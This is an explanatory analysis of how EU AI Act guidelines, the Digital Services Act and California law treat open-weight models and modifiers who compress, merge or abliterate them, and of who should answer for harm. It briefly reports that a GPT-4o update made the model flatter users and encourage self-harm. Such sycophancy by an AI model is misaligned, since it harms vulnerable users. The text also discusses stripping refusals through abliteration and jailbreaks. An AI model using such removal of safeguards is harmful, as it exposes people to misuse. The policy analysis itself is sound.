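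Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Under the Commission's reading, a licence doesn't qualify as free and open-source if it restricts use above a certain number of users, so Llama's licence, with its 700-million-user threshold, appears not to qualify. Apache 2.0 and MIT have no comparable restriction. A licence may include proportionate safety restrictions, so a ban on building weapons doesn't necessarily disqualify it.

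The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ by the same formula. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

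Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B, have until August 2027 to comply.

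### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a change that uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model, or about 2.4 × 10²³ operations for Llama 3.1 8B.

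| Work on Llama 3.1 8B | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3 times |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1/500,000 |
| Importance matrix from 164,000 tokens | At most 7.9 × 10¹⁵ | About 1/30 million |

A modifier would need to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, far more than a hobbyist could afford. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ floating-point operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the lower figure still corresponds to about 700 billion tokens.

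The Commission's draft guidelines had set a stricter limit of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original model, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The fine-tune in the table would still have fallen below that limit, by a factor of about 6,000. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models unequally.

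In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, it says that few modifications currently meet the threshold and that the rule is mainly forward-looking. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

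The rule does not seem to have changed since. *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions no new threshold for modifiers. It dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, while the Commission's publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives 18 July 2025. Since the second date has the same day and month as the Commission's, an error is more likely than a revision.

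A modifier who became a provider would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the new version does too, and the modifier would have to notify the Commission and take on the additional safety duties.

### Quantization, merging and abliteration under the EU rule

The European Commission's guidelines mention quantization once, alongside merging and distillation (training one model on another's output), as a technique that providers use during development. Under the guidelines, anything the provider does to a model after the main training run counts as part of the same model, so Qwen's own GGUF files of Qwen3-8B are still Qwen's model.

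A volunteer's copy falls under the one-third rule instead. Plain rounding involves no training, so it uses none of the compute that counts towards the threshold. Running sample text through a model to build an importance matrix is not training either, and the compute it uses would be negligible even if it counted. A volunteer who only compresses Llama therefore does not become a provider under this test.

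The rules for merging are less clear. When someone combines existing weights, the guidelines count the compute that went into those weights towards the merged model's cumulative total. This probably isn't meant to apply to the test for modifiers, because the cumulative total is used to determine systemic risk, whereas the test concerns the compute "used for the modification", and merging itself uses almost none. If it did apply, a merge of two models that different companies had trained from scratch could exceed the one-third threshold without any new training, and a hobbyist who merged them on a laptop would become a provider. But most merges combine fine-tunes of one original, so the parents add little compute of their own.

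The guidelines do not mention abliteration or any other way of removing refusals. Under the compute test, someone who abliterates a model does not become a provider, because editing the weights takes very little computation. Under the broader principle, they could become one, since removing refusals from a highly capable model might significantly change its systemic risk. The Commission could take this view, because it calls the compute threshold indicative and requires a case-by-case assessment. This is unlikely for now, because the Commission's FAQ ties the exceptional cases to the one-third threshold.

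The test is weak because compute measures how much someone trained a model, and abliteration has a large effect with hardly any training. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive modifications will change the risk. This implies that developers of systemic-risk models should foresee smaller changes, including the removal of refusals. But the developer of an 8-billion-parameter model without systemic risk has no duty under these rules to assess that danger, and the producer of the modified version usually has no duties as a provider.

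Volunteers may also fall outside the rules because the Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include models given away for free. The guidelines do not discuss hobbyists who upload models in their spare time. A company that sells access to an uncensored model is clearly acting commercially, but it could still be far below the compute threshold.

None of this settles who must compensate a victim. The guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly leave aside other EU laws, including those on liability.

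### Hubs, application builders and users in the EU

According to the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider, and the hub is not. Hubs instead come under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act protects a hosting service from liability for illegal material that users upload, provided the service doesn't know about it or acts quickly once it does. A hub has no general duty to monitor what it stores, but it must let people report illegal material and give uploaders reasons when it restricts their content.

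These duties concern illegal content. Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act makes a text model illegal just because it rarely refuses requests, so a report that a model is uncensored does not by itself oblige a hub to remove it. A report that a model contains malware may.

A new EU ban shows how legislators might deal with the removal of safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate depictions of people without their consent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers providers of general-purpose AI. Mayer Brown describes it as covering images, video and audio, so it matters little for models that generate only text.

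The ban applies to systems designed for such material and to systems that foreseeably produce it because their providers took no adequate precautions. The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training as one possible precaution. Providers should expect people to find ways around their precautions that work "without significant technical modification", which seems to include jailbreak prompts but not retraining. Abliteration is harder to classify because it changes the weights but takes little skill with a tool like Heretic. When people get around the precautions, the provider need only take measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the text gives open-source releases as an example.

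A programmer who builds a chatbot on a downloaded model is normally the provider of an AI system, and separate rules apply to such providers. According to Mayer Brown, providers must tell people that they are talking to an AI, from 2 August 2026 for new systems, and must mark generated content, including text, in a machine-readable way from 2 December. Stricter rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment start in December 2027. Under draft guidance from May 2026, a builder who advertises a system for general use without excluding sensitive uses would have to follow the stricter rules.

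Anyone who builds a model into a product for the EU market can also take on the developer's duties. The European Commission treats them as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. They could then have to provide documentation about training that somebody else carried out.

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that use AI at work but not on people who use a model privately and non-professionally, though ordinary criminal law still applies to what those people do with it. The new ban also prohibits these companies from using any system, even a lawful one, to make the forbidden material.

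### United States

California's main rules on AI-generated content require disclosure that AI made it and don't cover whether a model refuses requests. According to CalMatters, the state's AI Transparency Act (originally SB 942) applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The National Law Review reports that since 2 August 2026 these providers have had to offer a free tool for detecting content from their systems, an optional visible label and a hidden marker.

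A second bill, the California Legislature's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)*, extends the law to hubs. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform "shall not knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place these disclosures. The definition covers websites that let Californians download a system's source code or weights, and Mayer Brown (2025) notes that it applies to both free and paid downloads. Hugging Face and Ollama's registry both seem to fit this definition.

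The hosting rule will probably have little effect on language models. The disclosure duties in the *California AI Transparency Act* cover images, video and audio but do not mention text, so a hub could host abliterated versions of every Llama text model without breaking this law. The rule is more likely to affect image models, but it is unclear whether it covers systems with fewer than a million users, whose makers have no disclosure duties. If it does, hubs might have to check many thousands of hobbyists' image models.

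If a provider learns that a licensee has altered its system to stop adding the disclosures, California law requires the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for licensees who remove a model's refusals, but it would be hard to apply to many open models. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright permission as irrevocable, and revoking a licence does not delete copies people already have.

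No US federal rule appears to require developers to build safeguards into open-weight models or to prevent others from removing them. Federal criminal law applies to people who use a model for crimes such as fraud or hacking, whether or not the model has safeguards.

### Who should answer for harm

Developers can foresee that someone will remove a popular model's refusals, because producers have already done so with thousands of models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and notes that release is irreversible. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have recalled its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in the same way. Only the developer decides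 what a model initially learns.

But if no safeguard is permanent, holding developers liable whenever someone removes one would penalize them for publishing weights. The public would also lose the independent research that open weights allow. A fairer standard would be whether the developer took reasonable precautions. One possible precaution is filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training text, since abliteration cannot restore what a model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, in one case using less than 1 percent of the training compute. But it was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss, and it may be unsuitable for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

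Producers of uncensored models are easier to blame because they remove refusals on purpose. Holding them responsible for that change would also leave developers free to publish. However, a producer seldom knows who will use a model, and the same file can help both a security tester and a criminal. Holding producers responsible would be reasonable when they advertise a model for attacks, but much less so when they publish a general model that somebody later misuses. Enforcement would also be difficult because most producers have published only one model, and many use pseudonyms that reveal neither a name nor a country.

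Intent is a poor basis for judging merges and compressed copies. Someone can merge a model without realizing that one of its distant ancestors was uncensored. A volunteer who compresses Meta's own release normally wants to preserve its behaviour, and mostly succeeds at the Q4_K_M compression level. It would be fair to hold that volunteer responsible for a careless or dishonest conversion, but hardly for harm that the original would also have caused.

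Targeting hubs and large redistributors is practical because there are few of them, their accounts are public, and a rule for one hub covers every repository on it. But they convert and host far more models than they could test, and most of those models are harmless. If they were liable for every file, they would have good reason to delete anything doubtful, including tools for legitimate security work. A narrower duty to act on specific reports and keep records of where a model came from would avoid much of this problem, and is close to what the Digital Services Act already expects for illegal content.

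Users who commit crimes with a model are the most direct cause of the harm, and existing law covers many of their acts. Punishing them leaves everyone else free to use the same file, but it happens only after the harm, and only if investigators find the person. Running a model on a private computer leaves no log with a provider. Even for servers open to the internet, SentinelLABS could not classify the network of up to 19 percent of hosts. If an owner has left a server open by mistake, the person misusing the model may be a stranger to the owner.

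SentinelLABS calls this situation a "governance inversion". Accountability is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms, which depend on a few model families from a small number of developers. Most regulation assumes instead that a company runs the service centrally and can watch for abuse and close accounts. A cloud provider can still shut down a misused server, but security teams often have no legal authority over a computer in someone's home. SentinelLABS recommends that developers monitor what happens to their models after release and set up ways to report flaws and coordinate responses to misuse.

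This is a good argument for giving developers duties before release, when they still have control. It is a weaker argument for holding them responsible for everything that happens afterwards, because the same data show how little of it they can see. It also leaves out the people between developers and users. A few accounts supply a large share of the compressed files, so users depend on a small number of intermediaries as well as on the developers, and the AI Act's rules for model providers mostly don't apply to those intermediaries.

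A modest duty for these accounts would be to state which model they started from and whether they know that anyone has removed its refusals. Converters already have most of this information, and stating it would take far less work than testing every file. The duty would help users, hubs and investigators establish who changed what, though it would not stop a dishonest publisher.
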